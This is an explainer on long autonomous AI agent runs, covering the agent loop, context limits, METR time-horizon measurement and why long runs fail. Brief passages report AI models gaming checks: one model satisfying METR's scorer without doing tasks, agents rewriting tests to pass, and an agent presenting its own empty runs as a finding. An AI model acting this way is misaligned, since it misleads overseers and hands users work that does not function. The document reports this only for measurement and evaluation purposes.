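# Long autonomous work by AI agents and how people direct and oversee it

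## What it means for an AI agent to work unattended

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It acts, reads the result, and acts again until it stops. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the tools are ordinary software such as a command line, a web browser, or an email account. A chatbot waits for a new message after each answer, but an agent can work for hours on an assignment, such as rewriting a program in another language, while the person who gave the assignment does something else. An agent works unattended when nobody reviews its actions as they happen. Programmers were the first to adopt agents of this kind, and most of the evidence about them still comes from programming.

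### The loop

Suppose an engineer has a payroll program in Python and wants the same program in Rust, a faster language. At six in the evening, the engineer tells an AI agent to port the program, keep its behaviour and stop when all the old tests pass, then goes home. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real port on a far larger scale, in which Bun, a big toolkit for JavaScript programmers, was moved from the language Zig to Rust. A pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Sumner's employer Anthropic, did much of the work.

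What happens after the engineer leaves is fairly mechanical. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern:

1. Software around the model assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The engineer's instruction comes last. Ahead of it stand general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and a description of where on the computer it is working.
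2. The model takes in the prompt and produces output. This is either a message for the engineer or a tool call, which is a request such as "list the files in this folder".
3. If the output is a tool call, the surrounding software carries it out. The model cannot open a file or run a test by itself. It can only produce the text that requests it.
4. The software adds the request and its result to the end of the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
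5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In the payroll port, the model spends the first rounds reading the old code. It then writes a first Rust file, runs a command to compile it, gets a screenful of compiler errors, and corrects the file. Several hundred rounds later it produces a message such as "the port is complete and all tests pass", and the loop stops because the message contains no tool call. A question would have stopped it for the same reason. Most of the result is in the files on the disk, and nothing in the loop guarantees that the final message describes them correctly.

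Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It gives the model its tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" to mean the same thing, but *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, defines the agent as whatever picks the next action and the harness as everything that lets it take many actions over time. The distinction is useful because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Claims about what a model can do overnight are therefore nearly always about the model and its harness together. How much each contributes is unsettled, and Chen and colleagues consider this the most consequential open measurement problem in the field.

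A run is one continuous piece of agent work on one assignment, from the instruction to the final stop. The whole overnight port is one run. If the agent asks the engineer a question at ten o'clock and continues after the answer, the question pauses the run without ending it.

### The context window and other limits

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so every request in Codex contains the full conversation history. This is why step 4 sends everything again. The history has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's output counts toward the same limit.

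The harness resends the whole prompt at every step, so the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the prompt at step 200 holds 200,000 tokens, and the harness has by then sent 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens. Bolin explains that providers avoid most of the cost by reusing earlier computation, which works as long as the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same. Reuse does not enlarge the context window, however, and an overnight port eventually overflows it. The harness must then shorten something, usually by compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. If the engineer's instruction included a rule about rounding half-cents and the summary leaves it out, the model works without that rule from then on.

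Chen and colleagues distinguish three independent things that people confuse. Long context is a property of the model, and means that a lot of text fits into one call. A long horizon is a property of the task, and means that it requires many actions. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available later. A bigger context window may help an agent with long work, but a harness that summarises heavily can complete a long task with a small window, and a model with a very large window may still keep nothing from one session to the next.

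*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) lists three limits besides the context window that a long run crosses: the lifetime of the computer process in which the agent runs, the interval at which a person looks in, and the time until some component breaks. In an ordinary chat, the user deals with all of these by reopening the window, explaining the situation again or restarting whatever crashed. When nobody is there, the harness has to do it. The Salesforce team had an agent work for ten days on reproducing a published machine-learning result, with a person checking in once a day. The agent's main session lost its context and resumed from files 47 times, and the agent referred 25 matters to the person. This was a single run, reported by the people who built the system, who call it "an existence proof rather than a benchmark".

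### Four meanings of "long"

"The agent worked for ten hours" could mean that the task would take a human ten hours, that the agent ran for ten hours of clock time, or that it went ten hours without human input. None of these durations determines how many steps the agent took, and those steps are what fill its context window.

Take the payroll port again, with invented numbers. A skilled engineer would need 40 hours for it. The agent starts at six in the evening and finishes at seven in the morning, 13 hours later, after 900 steps. At ten o'clock, before the first test run, it asks how to round half-cents and the engineer answers from the sofa, so the longest stretch without human input is nine hours. Now change the circumstances and leave the task alone:

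| Version of the port | Human time for the task | Clock time | Steps | Longest stretch of work without human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 hours | 13 hours | 900 | 9 hours |
| Each of 100 test runs takes six minutes longer | 40 hours | 23 hours | 900 | 19 hours |
| The engineer must approve every command | 40 hours | 4 days | 900 | a few minutes |
| Ten agents share the work | 40 hours | 3 hours | 1,500 | 2 hours |

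The slow tests stretch the run to 23 hours, which makes it sound more impressive, but the agent does no extra work. The team of ten agents finishes before the user goes to bed and does more work than any of the others.

Human time is the only measure of a task's length that stays fixed, so it is the natural measure of difficulty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses it to define an agent's time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time an agent can act alone, which is a common misreading. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up.

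METR also doesn't count a collection of small, independent tasks as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is different because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who has followed the earlier repairs. By this standard, porting forty unrelated one-hour scripts would not be a 40-hour task, but the payroll program could be one, because its tax module depends on choices made in the salary module.

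A mathematical result from 2026 shows that an AI agent can work for a long time with little human input. Jarred Sumner, the engineer of the Bun port, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner's only input at that point was to ask it to try again. According to Anthropic, it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that the main one starts and directs. The work took 31 million tokens of output and produced a new lower bound, a lesser result than settling the hypothesis.

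### Capability and permission

An agent's capability is what it could finish alone, and its permission is what people let it do alone. The engineer in the table who insists on approving every command has the same agent as everyone else but gives it less permission.

An agent's permissions can be set by a list of folders, a rule about when the agent must ask for approval, or a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer that the agent's commands cannot reach beyond). These limits may not cover every tool: Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies, and that tools users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch that off.

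Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that the models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

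Agents may well be capable of more autonomy than they are given in practice, but the evidence for this "overhang" is weaker than the term suggests. The study compares its figure of roughly 42 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human nearly five hours. As the study notes, the first figure measures clock time and the second measures how long a person would take. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish the five-hour task in one hour, which would remove most of the gap at the top end. The company's internal data are stronger evidence. From August to December, success on the hardest category of tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models would produce the same pattern even without an overhang, so the size of any overhang remains unknown.

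The study's more durable point is that autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than a model, because it depends on the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the product's design together. Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy compatibly, as the share of decisions an agent makes without a person. An agent's permissions can also exceed its abilities. An engineer who gives the overnight agent write access to the live salary database has granted it a great deal of autonomy, whether or not it can do payroll well.

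### Coherence

Long tasks require coherence, which short tasks hardly test. Chen and colleagues use the term to mean that an agent's actions stay consistent with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". An agent loses coherence when it drifts from the goal without noticing, forgets earlier commitments or contradicts itself.

In the payroll port, the agent might decide at nine o'clock to use exact decimal arithmetic for all sums of money. At three in the morning, after a compaction, it might write the overtime module with floating-point numbers, which are slightly inexact. Each file looks sensible on its own, but the combined program calculates people's pay wrong by a cent.

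Because the definition includes the word "evolving", an agent that drops its plan after tests show it to be bad is still coherent, provided that the rest of the work follows the new plan. A coherent agent can still be wrong. If it misreads the instruction at six o'clock and works from that misreading until dawn, its work is coherent, but the engineer gets the wrong program. A model may handle single steps very well but still fail to finish long tasks reliably, even with a harness around it. The survey's title refers to this shortfall, and the survey describes it as the main obstacle to lasting use of agents in practice.

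### From AutoGPT to runs of many days

In March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT, a program that had the model GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks and then prompt itself through them. It drew enormous interest but worked poorly, often repeating the same sub-task endlessly because it had lost track of what it had already done. By early 2026 Cursor, a maker of programming tools, had run hundreds of agents at once to build a web browser, producing over a million lines of code, according to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Fortune (2026) judged the browser buggy, incomplete and expensive. In February Choi (2026) reported in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* that one OpenAI agent had built a design tool from an empty folder in about 25 uninterrupted hours, writing some 30,000 lines of code, though the tool was "not perfect or production-ready".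 In June Anthropic said its new model, Fable 5, could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. In August Claude worked for eleven days, largely autonomously, on what Anthropic presents as the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics. Companies that build or sell agents wrote nearly all of these accounts and chose which runs to publish. The Fermat proof requires the least trust in the company's account, because a computer can check every step.

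A few successful long runs do not show whether the engineer with the payroll program would get the same result in everyday work. Can an agent's work stay coherent over hours and days, and on which kinds of task? How should people direct and supervise work they are not watching? How would organisations, and the risks they run, change if a great deal of work were done this way?

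## How long a task AI agents can complete

Measuring how often an overnight run like the payroll port would fail requires giving agents many tasks, with several attempts at each, and counting the failures. METR's time horizon is the best-known measurement of this kind. On METR's tasks, the best agents of late 2026 have a roughly even chance of completing work that takes a person a full week. OpenAI and Google have counted how often agents finish tasks assigned by the companies' own employees, and those counts imply far shorter horizons, by a factor of 30 or more in one comparison.

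### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing skilled professionals on a suite of tasks, mainly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays the professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agent will get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs four hours and another needs nine, the task counts as six hours long, because 6 is the square root of 4 × 9. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to check the task for errors.

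The people METR hires have never seen the code before, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an experienced insider would need. If the payroll engineer needs 40 hours for the port because they know the old program well, a contractor might need 80, and METR would count it as an 80-hour task.

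To test an agent, METR chooses a harness, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and then launches six independent runs on each task in the real test, with a limit on tokens and time. There are about a thousand runs in total, and each one passes or fails. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have tricked the scoring program, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores.

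The last step turns a thousand passes and failures into one number. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the model's curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), or 50%. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts β from the number inside σ, so going from one hour to two lowers that number by as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

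The fitting procedure picks the h and β under which the observed passes and failures would have been most likely. METR (2026), in a note by one of its researchers on the assumptions behind the model, explains that the tasks come in about 80 families of similar problems, and that each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size. Sixteen variants of one puzzle therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks. (The note uses natural logarithms, which gives β a different value but produces the same curve.)

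Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Twelve is eight times 1.5, so the two horizons are three doublings apart. The number inside σ has to be ln 4, or about 1.39, for the chance of success to be 80%. So 3β = 1.39, and β is about 0.46. A 40-hour task like the payroll port is 1.74 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The number inside σ is then −0.46 × 1.74 = −0.80, and the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + e⁰·⁸⁰), or about 31%. The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

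| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 72% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |
| 160 hours | 15% |

An agent's success rate falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails one in fourteen tasks that take a person 15 minutes, yet completes about one in seven that take a person a month. According to the formula, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds or less, so a long 50% horizon is a poor guide to what people can hand over without checking. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

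Running the port four times would help the engineer less than a 31% chance of success suggests, because attempts at the same task are not independent. If they were, at least one of the four would succeed with a probability of 77%. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which of these groups the payroll port belongs to, and repeating the run doesn't change that.

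METR also calculates how much the horizon could vary by chance. It randomly draws task families from its data, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It does this many times and uses the range that covers 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks were in the suite, but not for errors in the human completion times.

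### From hours to a working week

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it used 170 tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The next version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, followed in January 2026 with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

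Part of that apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. When METR remeasured many of the same models on the new suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Raising the estimates for recent models and lowering those for older ones makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

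These are METR's estimates on the 1.1 suite for some of the leading models of the period:

| Model | METR first published an estimate | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
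| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to be consistent with either no progress since Opus 4.5 or a twelvefold jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that people have guessed the lengths of most of them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. An agent that passes nearly every task also leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

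In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. None of the tasks takes a person longer than 30 hours, so METR could only estimate a time horizon of 50 or 100 hours by extending the curve beyond its data.

METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. The two figures differ by a factor of about 25, even though they come from the same runs. The higher one is at least nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. The lower one is the useful figure for anyone who wants the payroll program ported, because an agent can make the tests pass by rewriting them without porting the program.

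METR replaced the exhausted suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results, which are that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The working week presumably refers to the 50% horizon. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon becomes a 40-hour one in a little over six months, which fits the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 well. This is a good sign for the method, because the long tasks missing from the old suite did not break the trend.

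Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. Accounts of this result vary in harshness, so the safest reading is that no design was clearly good enough to use. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

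Newsroom America connects the difference to training. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vague and may take months to show. If that explanation is right, the length of checkable tasks that agents can complete can keep rising steeply without agents improving as quickly at the rest of an engineer's job.

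### How much the numbers depend on METR's choices

Even for checkable tasks, the horizon is sensitive to details that have little to do with the agent. The METR researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

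The researcher tried about ten other reasonable curves. These changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. A mistake in METR's software had a smaller effect. Until March 2026, the software included an extra term that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

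A model's time horizon can depend heavily on a few tasks that METR could reasonably have left out of its suite. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. For most models the change was only 5% to 10%. Five machine-learning tasks accounted for nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop. On one of them, success had risen from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6, which raises the suspicion that the model had seen the tasks in training. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because Anthropic told it that it hadn't trained on the tasks and Opus 4.6 is also good at others of the same type.

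The human times used to measure task length are also imprecise. METR's researcher found that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably have the most exaggerated times, since extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although the researcher could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

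*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if an engineer gives up on a task after ten hours, those hours don't count toward the task's length. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

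The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, since the long tasks would then look shorter than they should relative to the short ones. Checking this requires data that METR hasn't published.

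A task's difficulty for an AI model also doesn't rise evenly with the time the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and fits a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. On this curve, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes the curve is close to METR's assumption, so this criticism affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part.

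The choice of tasks remains the biggest uncertainty, and METR agrees. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, with estimated human times, and puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, with an interval of 22 to 62. That is three times METR's figure for the same model in the same month. The doubling time, about five months, is again similar to METR's. The trend in horizons therefore deserves much more confidence than any particular horizon, and a figure such as "12 hours" means little without the name of the task suite.

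### How often agents finish the work people give them

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examines how agents performed in the company's own research organisation rather than on a benchmark. An AI agent went through the recorded sessions, sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people had to help a lot. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, meaning that a person corrected, answered or interrupted the agent.

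In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the interventions, because OpenAI defines the intern as working "under human direction", which requires a person to stay involved while it works.

A second OpenAI report, the November *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents working without any intervention finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

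OpenAI's figures have weaknesses that METR's don't. Nobody timed a person on these tasks, so the hours are estimates. An AI model judged success, which it could do only when the session left evidence of the outcome, so the figures may favour tasks with a clear result. OpenAI also chose what to publish. But these are tasks that somebody wanted done, with the vague instructions and faulty tools found in ordinary workplaces, and METR's suite has very little of that.

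Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded agents on its own work by the standard it applies to its staff. For each task, the group wrote a rubric listing what a good result must have. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

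The failures were often easy to miss at a quick look. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's house style, produced a graph too crammed with information to communicate anything. Agents did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step.

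Newer models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the November test met the group's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's percentages show that an agent can do most of a task and still leave a person to find what is wrong, but they are not time horizons and cannot be converted into hours.

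### Does the benchmark overstate what agents can do?

The day after METR's November update, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the two sets of figures at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He uses data from OpenAI's November report and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam uses horizons that people have calculated from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

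By this calculation, the best model available on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those at about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he uses the index scores of the models the companies were actually running. He adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. He attributes the gap to benchmark designers needing tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which selects for tidy tasks. If he is right, forecasts that extend METR's trend to AI systems doing years of human work by 2027 would start from too long a horizon.

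Much of this is consistent with what METR says about its own method. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A ratio of 33 is well within that range. The dispute is mostly about what causes the gap, and Naam's critics have offered several explanations. These can be tried on the curve from the worked example, in which the 80% horizon is one-eighth of the 50% horizon. Real curves have other slopes, so the results are only rough.

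Some critics suggest that Anthropic, which has published no comparable data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the ratio is about four times higher when Naam uses the best model available (133) than when he uses OpenAI's own (33). It can't explain the ratio of 33, because that comparison uses the same model on both sides.

The horizons are estimates based on the Capabilities Index, which seems unreliable for this purpose. In Epoch's own test, two models that tied on the index were 17 points apart on real tasks. METR has since measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at 40 hours, which corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours on the example curve. That is still 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, only a slightly smaller gap than the estimate gave.

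**Some tasks are impossible.** Employees sometimes ask for things that no agent could deliver, such as an analysis of deleted data. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, and people have completed many of the others. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones, since 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94. On the example curve, it does so at one sixty-fourth of the 50% horizon instead of one-eighth. The 80% horizon of an agent with a 12-hour horizon would fall from 90 minutes to 11, even though the agent's ability hadn't changed. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would never reach 80% at any task length.

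If 15% of the requested tasks were impossible, that alone could shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of eight or more. But it would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.7, and the gap in OpenAI's data is large at 50% too. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 85% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks in that range unaided. Impossible tasks could explain this whole gap only if nearly half of the requests were impossible, which is hard to believe when researchers keep using the tool every day.

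**An intervention is not always a failure.** OpenAI's 46% excludes every task in which a person stepped in, including those that ended well. METR's agents never need a person to step in, because their instructions are complete from the start. A researcher, however, may interrupt an agent because its first results suggest a better question. If four in ten of the successes on two-to-four-hour tasks had some human help, the total success rate would be 77%, much closer to the expected 85%. OpenAI's September finding that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had help makes that assumption plausible. Interventions could therefore explain much of the gap at 50%, but for anyone who wants to leave an agent alone overnight, a task that needed help still counts as a failure, even if the agent was not at fault.

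**METR and OpenAI may be estimating different people's hours.** METR's hours are the time a contractor new to the code would need. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to an insider's time, and an insider would need a third as long, that would explain a factor of three in the gap. OpenAI doesn't say whose time it estimates, so this could explain a large part of the gap or none of it.

The mix of tasks could explain all of Naam's gap between the benchmark and the company. Inside OpenAI, success ranged from 79% on checking training runs to 25% on complex inference code. On the example curve, success falls that far when a task becomes 38 times longer. Unless the inference code tasks were in fact much longer, the difference between these two kinds of work is as large as Naam's gap. This explanation is close to what Naam himself believes, but it weakens the claim that METR's chart is wrong. The chart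 would be about right for clear, checkable tasks and far too optimistic for many others, and a company's average would depend on how much of each it gives to agents.

Scoring may also contribute. METR (2025) found that code that passes an automatic test can still fall short in formatting or general quality, and concluded that automatic scoring may overestimate how well agents do in practice. This helps explain why agents do so much worse by Epoch's standard than on benchmarks. Whether it matters for the comparison with OpenAI depends on how strict OpenAI's automatic judge was.

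These explanations overlap, so multiplying their effects together can't show that they account for the whole gap. For example, messy tasks need more interventions, and an impossible task may look merely messy until the agent has spent an hour on it. Task mix and human help probably explain most of the gap, since each could account for a large part of the shortfall at 50%, where impossible tasks have only a weak effect.

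Naam also claims that agents are improving more slowly on real work, but the evidence for this is weaker than for his claim about their present level. OpenAI's unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in the November report. On the example curve, this means the horizon grew almost fivefold (2.3 doublings) in seven or eight months, doubling every three to three and a half months, about as fast as on METR's benchmark. Some of the gain may have come from researchers learning to write better instructions or pick more suitable tasks. Naam's finding of slower growth covers different months and uses 80% reliability, so both findings can be true. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if the pace since March continues, agents on real work would be about a year and a half behind the benchmark. The present level matters more to the engineer with the 40-hour payroll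 port. Unless the job is unusually tidy, the agent in the worked example has well below a 31% chance of finishing it by morning.

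## Why long runs go wrong

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail than a short one, and small errors add up. This explains much of the fall in success rates as tasks get longer, but agents can also make more errors per step as a run goes on, forget the rules they started with, or drift from the goal.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would almost never complete the 900 steps of the payroll port.

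Real agents do better than this because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. For example, when a new Rust file doesn't compile, the compiler reports the error and the agent fixes it. If the agent fixes 90% of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, and the same 100 steps succeed with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

More generally, if e is the error rate per step and c is the share of errors the agent repairs, the chance of success is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. Making a tenth as many errors has exactly the same effect as missing a tenth as many:

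| Steps right first time | Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 41% |
| 99.9% | none | 90% | 41% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 91% |

A good test suite can therefore help as much as a much better model. But the formula treats every error as equally easy to find. An agent that misreads the rule about half-cents will probably repeat the misreading in its tests, so they won't catch it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem. When the same agent does the work and judges whether it is finished, a wrong judgement can enter the agent's record as a fact, and later decisions build on it.

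Compounding also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an agent with accuracy p on each step has a chance s of completing ln s / ln p steps. An agent therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Task length grows tenfold, but a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation.

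### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's measurements. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, which is also its half-life. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing a day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, because it has to get through both days without failing.

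Solving S(t) = q for t gives the horizon for any other success rate q, t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/q). For 80% the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% it is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. As a check, 0.8³ is about 51% and 0.99⁶⁹ is about 50%.

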